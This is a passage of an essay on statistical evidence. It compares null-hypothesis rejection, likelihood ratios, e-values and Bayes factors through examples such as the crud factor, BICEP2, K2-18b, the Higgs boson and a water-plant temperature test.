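The Minnesota data don't support a figure as large as 0.30. With 57,000 students, a correlation of about 0.008 between two yes-or-no answers is enough for significance at the 5% level. The survey is good evidence that few of these null hypotheses are exactly true, but the share of significant pairs does not show how large the correlations are.

Meehl's evidence for larger correlations came mostly from psychological tests. The clinical scales of the MMPI, a widely used personality questionnaire, typically correlated with one another at 0.35 to 0.40. But people answer all of its scales by the same method and usually in one sitting, which could produce some of the correlation. Meehl mentioned this problem and admitted that nobody had accurate information about the average size of the crud factor in any field.

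The size matters a great deal. The table repeats his calculation for smaller background correlations and for a larger study.

| True background correlation | Worthless theory succeeds, 37 per group | Worthless theory succeeds, 1,000 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 6% | 28% |
| 0.10 | 9% | 49% |
| 0.30 | 33% | 50% |

If the typical correlation is 0.10, Meehl's argument has little force for small studies but almost full force for large ones. Some researchers have suggested that the crud factor may be about that large in certain areas. Ferguson and Heene (2021), in *Providing a Lower-Bound Estimate for Psychology's Crud Factor*, tried to estimate its minimum size in research on aggression.

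Orben and Lakens are more sceptical about how people use the idea. They describe the crud factor, as quoted in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026), as the concept that causal structures connect all variables in correlational research, so that any dataset has "real nonzero correlations" between all of them. Their 2020 review, *Crud (Re)Defined*, reports that psychologists often misunderstand this concept and use it to dismiss small effects they don't like. It also questions whether anyone can prove that a crud factor exists or estimate its size. These criticisms are fair, because someone who calls a correlation of 0.05 "just crud" has offered no better evidence for that explanation than the original researcher had for theirs.

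A researcher could respond by changing the null hypothesis, testing whether a correlation is unusual among the correlations between arbitrary pairs of variables in the same field rather than whether it differs from zero. If those correlations are typically around 0.10, a correlation of 0.12 is ordinary, however small its p-value. But *The Crud Factor*, an interactive web page, warns that when the effect a researcher is looking for is about as large as these background correlations, no threshold can reliably separate the two. Collecting more data would not help, because it would only measure the background correlations more precisely.

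It is also unclear how far the argument applies to randomised experiments. In 1967 Meehl thought it still applied strongly to them, though he expected the effects to be smaller. He expected hungry people to name colours at a different speed from people who had just eaten, since hunger affects arousal and arousal affects almost everything. By 1990 he had restricted his thesis to correlational studies and to experiments that depend on differences the participants bring with them, such as introversion. Lykken and several graduate students told him this was too cautious.

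Oktar (2024) sees slow progress since 1990, including more diverse samples, international collaborations and more meta-analyses, which combine many studies. But meta-analyses don't test the links between findings. Oktar notes that even if honesty makes people happier and happiness lowers blood pressure, it doesn't follow that honesty lowers blood pressure.

### Gravitational waves or dust

Physicists can also reject a null hypothesis for reasons unrelated to their theory. In March 2014 the team behind BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, announced that it had found traces of gravitational waves from the beginning of the universe. According to the theory of inflation, the universe expanded extremely fast in its first fraction of a second. This expansion would have produced gravitational waves that left a faint swirling pattern, called B-modes, in the polarisation of the oldest light in the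 sky.

*Detection of B-Mode Polarization at Degree Angular Scales by BICEP2* (2014) measures the strength of primordial gravitational waves by a number called *r*. The null hypothesis was that *r* is zero and the only B-modes come from a known effect, the bending of light by matter along its path. The alternative kept that effect but had *r* above zero. The best fit was an *r* of 0.20, and the team rejected zero at 7 sigma, meaning that the result was as improbable under the null as a normally distributed measurement seven standard deviations from its mean. A one-sided p-value at 7 sigma is about one in a trillion.

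The alternative the team tested didn't include dust in our own galaxy, which also emits polarised light and can produce the same pattern. The team checked several models of the dust, and these predicted a signal five to ten times weaker than the one observed. But the team conceded in the published paper that existing data did not constrain these models well enough to rule out dust as the source of the whole excess. The team also compared its data with data from an older telescope that observed at a different frequency, but this disfavoured dust by only 1.7 sigma.

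The evidence against "no signal" was 7 sigma, but the evidence distinguishing gravitational waves from dust was 1.7 sigma. A longer observation with the same telescope at the same frequency would have increased the first number but had little effect on the second.

The two explanations differ in how the signal changes with frequency. Dust is much brighter at high frequencies, and the Planck satellite had measured polarisation across the whole sky at up to 353 gigahertz, compared with BICEP2's 150. In *Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data* (2015), the two teams fitted a model that allowed for both dust and gravitational waves. They found strong evidence for dust and no significant evidence for the waves, and set an upper limit on *r* of 0.12 at 95% confidence. By 2021 further observations from the South Pole had lowered the limit to 0.036.

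The original rejection was correct, because the later data confirmed that there was more B-mode polarisation than the null predicted. The mistake was to assume that the null could be false only if *r* was above zero.

### A gas on a distant planet

K2-18b is a planet about 124 light-years away, larger than Earth and smaller than Neptune. When it passes in front of its star, the gases in its atmosphere absorb starlight at particular wavelengths. *New Constraints on DMS and DMDS in the Atmosphere of K2-18 b from JWST MIRI* (Madhusudhan et al., 2025) reports measurements of this absorption made with the James Webb Space Telescope.

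The researchers' first null hypothesis was a featureless spectrum, with the same absorption at every wavelength. They rejected it at 3.4 sigma in favour of their standard model of the atmosphere. They then compared models with and without two gases, dimethyl sulfide and dimethyl disulfide, and reported evidence at 3 sigma for at least one of them. On Earth, dimethyl sulfide comes mostly from plankton and other living things, so the result made headlines as a possible sign of life.

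To infer life from the rejection of a featureless spectrum, one has to assume that the features are real, that one of these gases caused them, and that something alive produced the gas. Other astronomers soon questioned each assumption.

Taylor (2025), in *Are there Spectral Features in the MIRI/LRS Transmission Spectrum of K2-18b?*, tested the flat line against a simple bell-shaped bump instead of a full model of the atmosphere. The flat line did better in five of six tests. Placing the bump where the two gases absorb most strongly gave it a slight preference of about 2 sigma. So the evidence against a featureless spectrum depended on which alternative was tested. Stevenson and colleagues (2025), in *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life*, found that the spectrum changed when they grouped the wavelengths differently. They thought instrument noise was the most likely source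 of the features.

In *Challenges in the detection of gases in exoplanet atmospheres*, Welbanks and colleagues (2025) kept the published spectrum but considered 90 molecules, where the original analysis had considered about 20. Many models without either sulfur gas fitted the data as well or better, including some with propyne, a simple hydrocarbon. The 3-sigma figure measured how much adding dimethyl sulfide or its relative improved a model that otherwise contained only gases from the shorter list. If the model includes another gas that can account for the same features, adding dimethyl sulfide no longer improves the fit much.

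Madhusudhan's group responded with a search of about 650 molecules, in which dimethyl sulfide remained one of a few promising candidates. That is a reason to keep looking for it, but it is weaker evidence than a detection. Even a secure detection would leave open whether life produced the dimethyl sulfide, since researchers have also found it in a comet, where presumably nothing was alive.

The reanalyses used the same few hours of mid-infrared data, so they could show that the evidence was weak but not that the gas was absent. Madhusudhan's team suggested that another 16 to 24 hours of telescope time might raise the significance to 5 sigma. More data would help show whether the features are real. But rejecting a featureless spectrum, or even a short list of other gases, at 5 sigma would not identify the gas. To identify it, astronomers need observations at wavelengths where dimethyl sulfide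 and the other candidate gases absorb differently, and better laboratory measurements of how each gas absorbs.

### How physicists identified the Higgs boson

The physicist John Platt recommended designing experiments so that different results would exclude different hypotheses. *Asking Statistical Questions* quotes the question he wanted scientists to ask of any experiment: "But sir, what hypothesis does your experiment disprove?" In 2012, the search that led to the Higgs boson disproved only the hypothesis that known particles alone could account for the data.

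The standard model of particle physics predicted a particle called the Higgs boson but not its mass. Two teams at CERN, ATLAS and CMS, looked for it in the debris of proton collisions. Their null hypothesis was that the debris came only from known processes, and their alternative added a Higgs boson of a given mass. In July 2012 both teams announced an excess of events at a mass of about 125 gigaelectronvolts (GeV, the unit physicists use for particle masses). ATLAS reported 5.9 sigma and CMS 5.0. Both results met the 5-sigma standard for a discovery in particle physics that Fletcher and Mayo-Wilson mention.

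ATLAS and CMS worded the titles of their papers carefully. ATLAS announced "a new particle in the search for the Standard Model Higgs boson", and CMS announced "a new boson". An excess at 125 GeV could also have come from a particle with a different spin (a kind of built-in rotation) or parity (how it behaves under mirror reflection), or from a Higgs-like particle that interacted with other particles more or less strongly than the standard model predicts.

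The new particle sometimes decayed into two photons, which a spin-1 particle cannot do, so CMS ruled out spin 1 in its first paper, assuming that a single particle was responsible. To test the other rivals, the teams studied the directions in which the decay products travelled. The standard model's Higgs boson has spin 0 and positive parity, and particles with other spins or parity would produce different patterns of angles. In *Evidence for the spin-0 nature of the Higgs boson using ATLAS data* (2013), ATLAS compared this hypothesis with specific models of particles with spin 0 and negative parity, spin 1 with either parity, and spin 2 with positive parity. It excluded each of them at a confidence level above 97.8%.

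These later tests had much lower statistical significance than the discovery, since 97.8% is only about 2 sigma. But they did more to identify the particle because each tested a specific alternative whose predictions differed from the standard model's. If the particle's parity had been negative, the same measurements would probably have excluded the standard model's Higgs boson instead.

The teams then measured how strongly the particle interacts with others. These measurements were the kind of risky test that Meehl admired in physics, because once the mass was known, the standard model predicted how often collisions should produce the particle and how often it should decay in each possible way. A combined analysis by ATLAS and CMS in 2016 found an overall rate 1.09 times the predicted one, with an uncertainty of about 0.11. In 2018 both teams observed the particle decaying into bottom quarks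 and appearing together with top quarks, again at rates consistent with the theory. There would be no reason to expect some other particle with a mass of 125 GeV to match all of these predictions.

ATLAS excluded only particular spin-2 models, not every possible one. Some theories include several Higgs bosons, one of which can behave almost exactly like the standard model's. To tell these theories from the standard model, physicists must either find another of the predicted particles or measure the known one precisely enough to detect a small difference in its interactions.

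## Comparing two named hypotheses by likelihood

To identify the Higgs boson, ATLAS compared the standard model's prediction with one named rival at a time. The inspectors can likewise pick two possible means and calculate which makes their average of 152 more probable.

In 1965 Ian Hacking named the rule behind such comparisons the law of likelihood. Under this law, data favour hypothesis A over hypothesis B if they are more probable under A than under B, and the likelihood ratio measures how strongly. The statistician Richard Royall built a theory of evidence on the law. He called it "the basic rule for interpreting statistical evidence" in a 2004 passage that *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014) quotes. Philosophers call people who take this view likelihoodists.

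*The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing', 'evil demon' or 'determinist' hypothesis* (Lew, 2015) gives an example. You wake from unconsciousness, hear rain, and wonder what day it is. This week's forecast, on the wall, puts the chance of rain at 65% for Wednesday, 20% for Thursday, 1% for Saturday and zero for Monday. The rain favours Wednesday over Thursday by 3.25 to 1, and Thursday over Saturday by 20 to 1. It also favours Saturday over Monday by an infinite ratio, because it can't be raining on Monday, but Saturday is still a poor guess because rain is much more likely on Wednesday or Thursday.

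Bayes' theorem gives one reason to accept the law. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* points out, the evidence affects the posterior odds only through the likelihood ratio. Likelihoodists who want to avoid prior probabilities can't use this argument. Some of them treat the law as basic and judge it by whether it gives sensible answers in examples, so the counterexamples below matter a great deal to them.

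Pearson came close to this law in 1938, when he remarked that one should reject a hypothesis only if "some alternative hypothesis explains the observed events" better. He may have got the idea from W. S. Gosset, the inventor of Student's test. Saint-Mont quotes a 1926 letter in which Gosset told Pearson that people are much more inclined to doubt a hypothesis if there is an alternative to it.

### The rejection, member by member

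The table applies the law to the water plant, comparing members of the alternative with the null value of 150.

| Member of the alternative | An average of 152 favours | By |
|---|---|---|
| 150.1 | 150.1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 151 | 151 | 4.5 to 1 |
| 152 | 152 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 153 | 153 | 4.5 to 1 |
| 154 | Neither | 1 to 1 |
| 155 | 150 | 12 to 1 |
| 156 | 150 | 403 to 1 |
| 160 | 150 | 11 trillion to 1 |

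In this model, the closer a mean is to the observed average, the more probable it makes that average. The null value of 150 and a mean of 154 are both 2 degrees from the observed 152, so they make it equally probable, and every mean above 154 makes it less probable. If the water could be anywhere from 150 to 170 degrees, the result that led the inspectors to reject 150 favours 150 over the means in four fifths of the alternative's range.

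Pearson's condition is still met, since some means explain the average better than 150 does, but the likelihood ratio is never more than 7.4 to 1. Saint-Mont reports that Royall thought 8 a reasonable cut-off for such ratios, so a result with a p-value of 0.023 falls just short of it, even against the alternative that fits the data best.

### Rejecting the hypothesis that fits better

Suppose the plant has a single valve. If it works, the water leaves at 150 degrees, and if it has failed, the water leaves at 156. The readings average 152, so the likelihood ratio is 403 to 1 in favour of a working valve. Yet the most powerful test with an alpha of 0.023 has its cut-off at 152, so the inspectors reject 150 and accept 156, the only alternative in the model.

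To a likelihoodist, this looks like proof that the theory of testing is not about evidence. Frequentists reply that the inspectors chose a poor alpha. The table shows the results that other cut-offs would have given.

| Cut-off | False alarms if the mean is 150 | Misses if the mean is 156 |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 153 | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| 154 | 0.003% | 2.3% |

With a cut-off of 152, a false alarm is about 700 times as probable under 150 as a miss is under 156. If the inspectors move the cut-off to 153, both error rates become about 0.13%, and they keep 150 when the average is 152, which agrees with the likelihoods. Neyman and Pearson's theory does not require an alpha near 5%.

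I would go further in their defence: the cut-off of 152 might even be right.

If missing a failed valve would do 403 times as much harm as a false alarm, and the valve is beforehand as likely to have failed as to be working, the rule with the smallest expected harm starts rejecting 150 at 152. So shutting the plant can be a sensible precaution even when the evidence favours a working valve.

The reply supports using the test to guide action, but it doesn't make the verdict a measure of evidence. With the cut-off at 153, averages of 153.1 and 156 both lead to rejection, with the same two error rates. But the first favours 156 over 150 by only 1.8 to 1, while the second favours it by 66 million to 1. The reply also depends on people considering the alternative when they set alpha. Those who use 5% out of habit don't, and if alpha stays the same, the mismatch between verdict and evidence grows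 with the number of readings.

The second condition for a severe test is also not enough here to block the inference to a mean of 156. If the only possible means are 150 and 156, "the mean is 156" is false only if the mean is 150, and the probability of an average below 152 would then have been 0.977. The second condition is therefore met, and only the first, that the data agree with the claim, can block the inference. Mayo notes that in 2011 she and Spanos spelled out this agreement as a comparison of likelihoods, in which the data must be more probable under the claim than under its denial.

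### Composite hypotheses and their best-fitting members

The hypothesis "the mean is above 150" has no likelihood of its own, because it includes means that give the observed average very different probabilities. The observed average is fairly probable if the mean is 152 and practically impossible if it is 170. Similarly, if the forecast gives a 65% chance of rain on Wednesday and 1% on Saturday, it doesn't give a single probability of rain for a day that could be either one. To get one, we would have to give each day a weight, and the result would fall somewhere between 1% and 65%.

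Royall generally applied the law only to simple hypotheses, and *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) criticizes the law for this limitation. Lew quotes Allan Birnbaum, who also wrote that the likelihood approach has no concept of "evidence supporting a set of parameter points". To compare "above 150" with 150, one has to add something to the law. Bayesians average the likelihood over the values above 150, using prior weights. The other common method is to use the value above 150 that best fits the data.

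This second method gives the generalised likelihood ratio. At the water plant the best-fitting mean is 152, so the ratio is 7.4. In general it is exp(*z*²/2), where *z* is the number of standard errors between the average and the null value. The method requires no weights, but the ratio describes only the best-fitting value in the set. "Above 150", "above 151.9" and "either 152 or 170" all have a ratio of 7.4, because all three include 152.

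The method also can't produce evidence for 150 over "above 150". When the average is above 150, some member of the alternative fits better than the null, and when the average is 150 or lower, members just above 150 fit almost as well as the null. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, warn that choosing the best member can exaggerate the evidence for the alternative, especially if researchers decide when to stop by looking at the data. Even if the water is at exactly 150 degrees, inspectors who keep taking readings until their average is two standard errors above 150 will eventually succeed, and they can then report a ratio of 7.4 in favor of "above 150".

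The inspectors would find this much harder if they had to name the rival first. Herbert Robbins showed in 1970 that if the null is true, the probability that the ratio for a fixed rival ever reaches 8 is at most 1 in 8, however long they continue. Royall wrote that an unscrupulous researcher who tried to reach such a ratio would probably never succeed.

### "It had to happen this way"

Hacking's 1965 book included a rule to reject a hypothesis if and only if some rival is much better supported. The statistician George Barnard, himself a leading advocate of likelihood, objected in a 1972 review of the book that there is always such a rival, namely that "things just had to turn out the way they actually did".

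The laboratory's 60 heads in 100 tosses favour a coin that lands heads 60% of the time over a fair one by 7.5 to 1, and no other bias does better. But a fair coin gives any particular sequence of 100 results a probability of 1 in 2^100. The hypothesis that this exact sequence was inevitable gives it a probability of 1, so the sequence favours that hypothesis over a fair coin by about 10^30 to 1. Under Hacking's rule, we would have to reject every hypothesis that left much to chance.

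Royall answered by separating evidence from belief. He imagined someone shuffling an ordinary-looking deck of cards and turning over the ace of diamonds. The draw favours a trick deck of 52 aces of diamonds over a normal deck by 52 to 1. Royall accepted this but denied that one should therefore believe the deck is a trick one, since that may have been very implausible to begin with.

Mayo thinks that appealing to low prior belief "misidentifies what the problem really is". She objects that someone who chooses a hypothesis to fit the data has not tested it, however believable it is. In the earlier example, the regulator publishes only the highest average from 20 plants. This selection lowers the severity of the claim "above 150" from 0.977 to 0.63, but the likelihood ratio for 152 over 150 at that plant is 7.4 with or without the other 19.

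Counting the other hypotheses that someone might have chosen partly answers this complaint. There are 52 trick decks of this kind, one for each card. Someone who suspects a trick deck but has no idea which one must spread their suspicion evenly over all 52, so the ace of diamonds has a probability of 1 in 52, just as with a normal deck. Drawing the ace is therefore no evidence of a trick deck. The same reasoning applies to the 2^100 sequences that might have been inevitable. But this answer requires weighting the hypotheses, which likelihoodists had hoped to avoid.

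Lew replies without them, arguing that the law compares only values of a parameter within a single statistical model. A model of independent tosses contains every possible bias, but it doesn't contain "this sequence was inevitable", so the law doesn't apply to that hypothesis. This is correct for that model, but someone could write down a larger model that does contain the hypothesis.

Birnbaum published an example of this sort in 1969. An instrument measures an unknown whole number. Either it is exact, or its readings scatter up to 100 units on each side of the true value. Suppose it reads 17. The hypothesis that the true value is 17 and the instrument is exact gives this reading a probability of 1, while no hypothesis with an inexact instrument gives it more than about 1 in 100. The same is true of any other reading and its matching hypothesis, so even if the instrument is inexact, a single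 reading will always favour, by at least 100 to 1, some hypothesis on which it is exact.

Lew answers that the 100 to 1 ratio concerns a pair of claims, one about the true value and one about the instrument. To assess the instrument alone, he counts only how many different values turn up. One reading always gives one value, whether or not the instrument is exact, so the ratio is 1 to 1. If a second reading differed from the first, the instrument could not be exact. If it matched, the ratio would be about 150 to 1 in favor of an exact instrument, because an inexact one would give the same value twice only 0.7% of the time.

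This refutes the claim that one reading shows the instrument to be exact. But Lew had to decide which parameter mattered and then find a statistic that didn't depend on the other one, and the law of likelihood doesn't cover either step. The ratio is also 100 to 1 whether someone predicted the pair "17 and exact" or thought of it after seeing the reading, though most people would be impressed only by the prediction.

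By then some of the law's best-known supporters had abandoned it. Birnbaum gave up the likelihood approach, and Hacking wrote in 1972 of the "increasingly rare days when I will rank hypotheses in order of their likelihoods". According to Mayo, their main reason was that likelihood ratios limit the probability of error only when there are just two simple hypotheses, both named beforehand, and one of them is true. Hacking also doubted that a given ratio meant the same strength of evidence in every problem. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) agrees with him, but argues that calibrating the ratio could give it a constant meaning.

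### The better of two poor hypotheses

Barnard's objection concerns a rival that fits the data too well. In 2025 Mayo raised a different objection, that the better of two hypotheses may still fit poorly if the two don't cover all the possibilities. She calls it a fallacy to take data as good evidence for a hypothesis merely because another does much worse.

Her example, adapted from van Dongen and colleagues, compares "90% of swans are white" with "all swans are black". A single white swan makes the likelihood ratio infinite in favour of the first. If 3 of 10 observed swans are white, the ratio is still infinite, but a third hypothesis, "30% of swans are white", has a likelihood about 30,000 times higher than the 90% hypothesis.

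The water plant is a less extreme case. The average of 152 favours 153 over 150 by 4.5 to 1, though the severity of "above 153" is only 0.16. These figures don't conflict, because the likelihood ratio compares 153 only with 150, while the severity applies to the claim "above 153". A likelihood comparison closer to the severity question is between "153 or more" and "below 153", using the best-fitting value in each range. These values are 153 and 152, and the average favours 152 by 1.6 to 1.

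A likelihoodist can reply that the law concerns only evidence for 153 *over 150*, and that omitting "over 150" changes the claim. A report can also compare more than one pair by giving the likelihood of every mean in the model, which would show that 152 fits the data better than 153. The means with at least one-eighth the likelihood of 152 run from 149.96 to 154.04, nearly the same range as the 95% confidence interval.

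I find this reply convincing for the law itself, but less so for how people use it.

Mayo cites a test by the statistician Valen Johnson that sets the rival equal to the cut-off, which is 152.58 at the water plant with an alpha of 0.005. An average exactly at the cut-off gives the rival a likelihood ratio of 28 to 1 over 150, which counts as "strong evidence" for the rival on the usual scales. But the severity of the claim that the mean is above 152.58 is only 0.5. A reader who sees "strong evidence for 152.58" could easily miss that 151.6 also has a likelihood ratio of about 17 to 1 over 150.

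A deeper disagreement, which no example will settle, is over whether error probabilities bear on the evidence. Likelihoodists complain that Neyman–Pearson methods can treat the same evidence differently, for instance when two researchers get identical data but had different plans for when to stop collecting it. Mayo (2004), in *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence*, replies that this begs the question, because the evidence is the same only if error probabilities are irrelevant to it. She holds that, besides how well a hypothesis fits the data, one needs to know how often so good a fit would arise if the hypothesis were false.

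### E-values

E-values keep the likelihood ratio's form while limiting the rate of false alarms. An e-value is the observed value of a non-negative statistic whose expected value under the null is at most 1. Chugg and colleagues explain it as a bet in which you pay $1 for a ticket whose payoff depends on the data. If the null is true, the ticket pays $1 or less on average, so a large payoff is evidence against the null.

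The likelihood ratio of any named rival to a simple null is such a ticket. In Tabri's example with three outcomes, the ratios were 0.4, 1 and 2.5, and the outcomes had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the null, so the average payoff under the null is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5, or $1. The average is $1 for any such rival because multiplying each ratio by the outcome's probability under the null gives the outcome's probability under the rival, and those probabilities add up to 1.

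The limit on the average payoff also limits the error rate. If a ticket had more than a 5% chance of paying $20 or more under the null, those payoffs alone would bring the average above $1. So rejecting the null when the e-value reaches 20 keeps alpha at or below 0.05. The generalised likelihood ratio isn't an e-value at the water plant, because its average under the null is infinite.

The inspectors could have bought several different tickets before taking their readings:

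| Ticket | Payoff for an average of 152 |
|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of 152 to 150 | $7.40 |
| Likelihood ratio of 156 to 150 | A quarter of a cent |
| All or nothing, paying only if the average is at least 152 | $44 |

The last ticket is the inspectors' original test in another form. *Confidence and discoveries with e-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2021) shows that any critical region becomes an e-value if the ticket pays 1 divided by alpha inside the region and nothing outside it. All three tickets are fair, but their payoffs differ greatly, so the evidence depends on which bet the inspectors made. Chugg and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but add that p-values and Bayes factors involve choices too. A small e-value also need not support the null, since the second ticket's result favours 150 over 156 but not over 152.

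E-values are usually more cautious than p-values. Under the null, the first ticket has a probability of at most 0.135 of paying $7.40 or more, whereas the p-value is 0.023. But e-values let researchers add data whenever they like. Suppose the inspectors find the first result promising and take another 100 readings, which average 151.5. The same kind of ticket pays $2.70 on these readings, so reinvesting the first payoff would have given them $20. The 5% limit still holds, even though they continued only because of what they had seen. An ordinary p-value calculated from all 200 readings would not have this guarantee.

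### Detecting a bad random number generator

A bet against the null hypothesis can win a lot of money even if nobody believes the alternative hypothesis it is based on. Chugg and colleagues illustrate this with work by Ryabko and Monarev (2005), who ran the output of standard random number generators through file-compression programs such as zip. The null hypothesis is that the bits are independent fair coin tosses. Such bits have no pattern that zip could use to compress them, so if zip shortens the file substantially, something is wrong with the generator.

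The number of bits saved translates directly into an e-value:

1. Under the null, every string of *n* bits has a probability of 2^−*n*.
2. If zip turns a string into *L* bits, assign that string a probability of 2^−*L*. For suitable codes, a theorem called Kraft's inequality ensures that these numbers add up to at most 1 over all strings, so they behave like a probability distribution. Call it Q.
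3. The likelihood ratio of Q to the null is 2^(*n* − *L*), or 2 multiplied by itself once for each bit saved.

If zip saves 20 bits, the e-value is about a million. Fair tosses would produce a saving that large at most once in a million files, so the saving is excellent evidence against the null. By the law of likelihood, it also favors Q over the null by a million to one.

But Q is a by-product of the way zip looks for repetition, and nobody thinks it describes how the generator works. Suppose a faulty generator produces 1,000 good bits and then repeats them nine times, and zip reduces the resulting 10,000 bits to 1,200. Q gives this file 2^8,800 times the probability that fair tosses give it. Yet the hypothesis that the generator repeats itself every 1,000 bits gives the file a probability of 2^−1,000, which is 2^200 times what Q gives it.

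In Section 2, it seemed that people would need at least a vague idea of a rival hypothesis before they could call a coin that came up heads 500 times suspicious. Zip supplies such a rival and would compress 500 heads easily, but the rival only has to be good at winning bets against the null. To find the fault, an engineer would have to look at which repetitions zip had found and compare specific explanations of them.

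## Comparing hypotheses by posterior probability

A likelihood ratio compares explanations two at a time, but neither it nor a rejection shows how probable any of them is. The engineer with the faulty random number generator and the inspectors at the water plant would want to know these probabilities. They can calculate them with Bayes' theorem if they first give every hypothesis on their list a prior probability.

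### Six possible temperatures

Suppose the cooling system's manual lists five faults that a repair can leave behind, with mean water temperatures of 151, 152, 154, 155 and 156 degrees respectively. If the repair worked, the mean is 150. The inspectors think the repair is as likely to have worked as not, so they give 150 a prior probability of 0.5. They have no reason to expect one fault more than another, so they give each fault a prior probability of 0.1. They then take readings, which average 152.

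The calculation has four steps:

1. Find how probable each mean makes an average of 152. Only the relative sizes matter, so set the likelihood of 152, which fits best, at 1. The likelihood of 150 is then e⁻², or 0.135.
2. Multiply each likelihood by its prior probability. For 150, this gives 0.0677.
3. Add up the six products. The total is 0.243.
4. Divide each product by the total, so that the results add up to 1. For 150, this gives 0.278.

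The last column of the table repeats the calculation for someone who knows only that the test rejected 150. Their likelihood for each mean is the probability that the test rejects 150 if that mean is true.

| True mean | Prior | Likelihood of the average | Posterior given the average | Posterior given only "rejected" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.278 | 0.030 |
| 151 | 0.1 | 0.607 | 0.250 | 0.042 |
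| 152 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.412 | 0.133 |
| 154 | 0.1 | 0.135 | 0.056 | 0.261 |
| 155 | 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.266 |
| 156 | 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.267 |

The probability of "not 150" has risen from 0.5 to 0.72, so the readings support it. But three of the five means it includes have become less probable, and the probability of 156 has fallen by a factor of about 700. A hypothesis becomes more probable only if its likelihood is higher than 0.243, the average likelihood for the whole list weighted by the priors. Of the six means, only 151 and 152 have likelihoods that high. The most probable mean is now 152, but its probability is still below 0.5, and 150, which the test rejected, is second.

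The inspectors, who saw the average, know that a temperature of 156 degrees is almost impossible. Someone who had heard only that the null hypothesis was rejected would be 97% sure that the water was too hot, and would consider 156 degrees the most probable temperature, because the hottest water is the most likely to lead to a rejection.

They can also use the posteriors to decide whether to shut down the plant. The combined probability of the three means above the emergency threshold of 153 has fallen from a prior of 0.3 to a posterior of 0.06. If the priors were reasonable, shutting down makes sense when missing an emergency would be more than about 16 times as bad as a needless shutdown.

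### The Bayes factor for a whole alternative

"Not 150" has no likelihood until we weight the five faults by their prior probabilities. Each fault has a fifth of the alternative's prior probability, so the alternative's likelihood is the simple average of the five faults' likelihoods. Dividing this average by the likelihood of 150 gives a Bayes factor of 2.6. The Bayes factor is also the average of the five likelihood ratios against 150, which range from 7.4 for a mean of 152 to 0.002 for a mean of 156.

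The formula for two simple hypotheses still holds:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor.

Here the prior odds are 1 to 1, so the posterior odds are 2.6 to 1, which correspond to probabilities of 0.72 and 0.28. On a common scale that van Dongen and colleagues reproduce, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 counts as "anecdotal" evidence, though the p-value for the same readings is 0.023.

The Bayes factor doesn't depend on how probable the inspectors thought 150 was compared with the alternative as a whole. It does depend on how they divided the alternative's share among its members. If they had thought that only the first two faults could occur, with equal probability, the Bayes factor would have been 5.9. If they had expected only the three worst faults, it would have been 0.36, which favours 150. The null, the readings and the p-value would have been the same each time. (Spreading the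 weight over a wider range of means can also turn a Bayes factor round.)

Van Dongen and colleagues regard this dependence as a virtue, because researchers have to work out what their theory predicts before they can test it. They imagine a trial of two treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder, with 20 patients in each group. A vague hypothesis is that treatment A's success rate is below 50% and treatment B's is above 50%. A more specific hypothesis is that A's rate is between 20% and 30% and B's is between 70% and 80%. Suppose 5 patients recover with A and 15 with B, so that the observed rates of 25% and 75% fit both hypotheses perfectly. Compared with a model that treats every pair of success rates as equally likely, the vague hypothesis has a Bayes factor of 3.9 and the specific one has 16.5.

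The psychologist C. R. Gallistel (2009), in *The Importance of Proving the Null*, writes that "vague hypotheses can only be vaguely right". The vague hypothesis here covers a quarter of all possible pairs, so its Bayes factor could never exceed 4, however many patients recovered as predicted. The specific hypothesis covers 1% of them, so its limit is 100. But other results would have counted far more heavily against the specific hypothesis than against the vague one.

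That is a good argument when a theory predicts a range. The manual at the water plant lists particular faults, so the weights have some basis. A psychological theory that predicts only that one group will score higher than another gives no basis for choosing weights, and two researchers who accept the same theory could choose very different ones. Gallistel's remedy is to repeat the calculation for several limits on how large the effect could be and report the odds for each. Readers can then see whether the conclusion depends on the weights, though not which weights are right.

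### Favoured by the data and still improbable

Suppose the manufacturer's records show that 95 of every 100 repairs like this one succeed. The inspectors should then give 150 a prior probability of 0.95 and each of the five faults 0.01. The faults still have equal weights within the alternative, so the Bayes factor is still 2.6. The prior odds are now 19 to 1 against the alternative, and the Bayes factor reduces them to about 7 to 1 against.

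The readings are still evidence for "not 150", raising its probability from 5% to 12%, but the repair has probably worked. As with Royall's deck of cards, evidence can support a hypothesis without making it probable. Reporting the Bayes factor separately lets readers who trust different records multiply it by their own prior odds.

A large enough Bayes factor can overcome almost any prior. Sprenger describes a dispute that followed the 2012 announcement of the Higgs boson. The Bayesian statistician Tony O'Hagan complained that the 5-sigma standard made sense only if the boson's existence had an extremely small prior probability, or if announcing it wrongly would be a disaster. At 5 sigma, the best-fitting alternative has a likelihood about 270,000 times that of the null. Someone who had given that alternative one chance in 100 would now favour it by about 2,700 to 1. Someone would still favour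 the null only if they had given the alternative less than one chance in 270,000.

This overstates the case somewhat, because the physicists didn't know the particle's mass beforehand. Averaging over all the masses they considered would reduce the Bayes factor, which is one reason to set a strict standard even without doubting that the boson exists.

### A prior over every temperature

Most problems don't come with a manual, and the mean could be 151.37 as easily as 151. A continuous prior spreads the probability over the whole scale. Suppose the system might also overcool the water, so the inspectors use a normal prior centred on 150 with a standard deviation of 2 degrees.

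Using the formulas in Lopes and Polson's (2018) *Bayesian Hypothesis Testing*, the posterior is also normal. Its mean is a weighted average of the prior mean, 150, and the average of the readings, 152. Each weight is 1 divided by the variance (the squared standard deviation). The variance is 4 for the prior and 1 for the average of the readings, so the readings get four times the weight. The posterior therefore has a mean of 151.6 and a standard deviation of 0.89.

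A continuous prior gives every exact value a probability of zero, including 150, and no data can change that. To allow for the possibility of exactly 150, the inspectors have to give that value a positive probability, as they did with the manual. The table compares the continuous prior with one that puts half the probability on 150 and spreads the other half as before.

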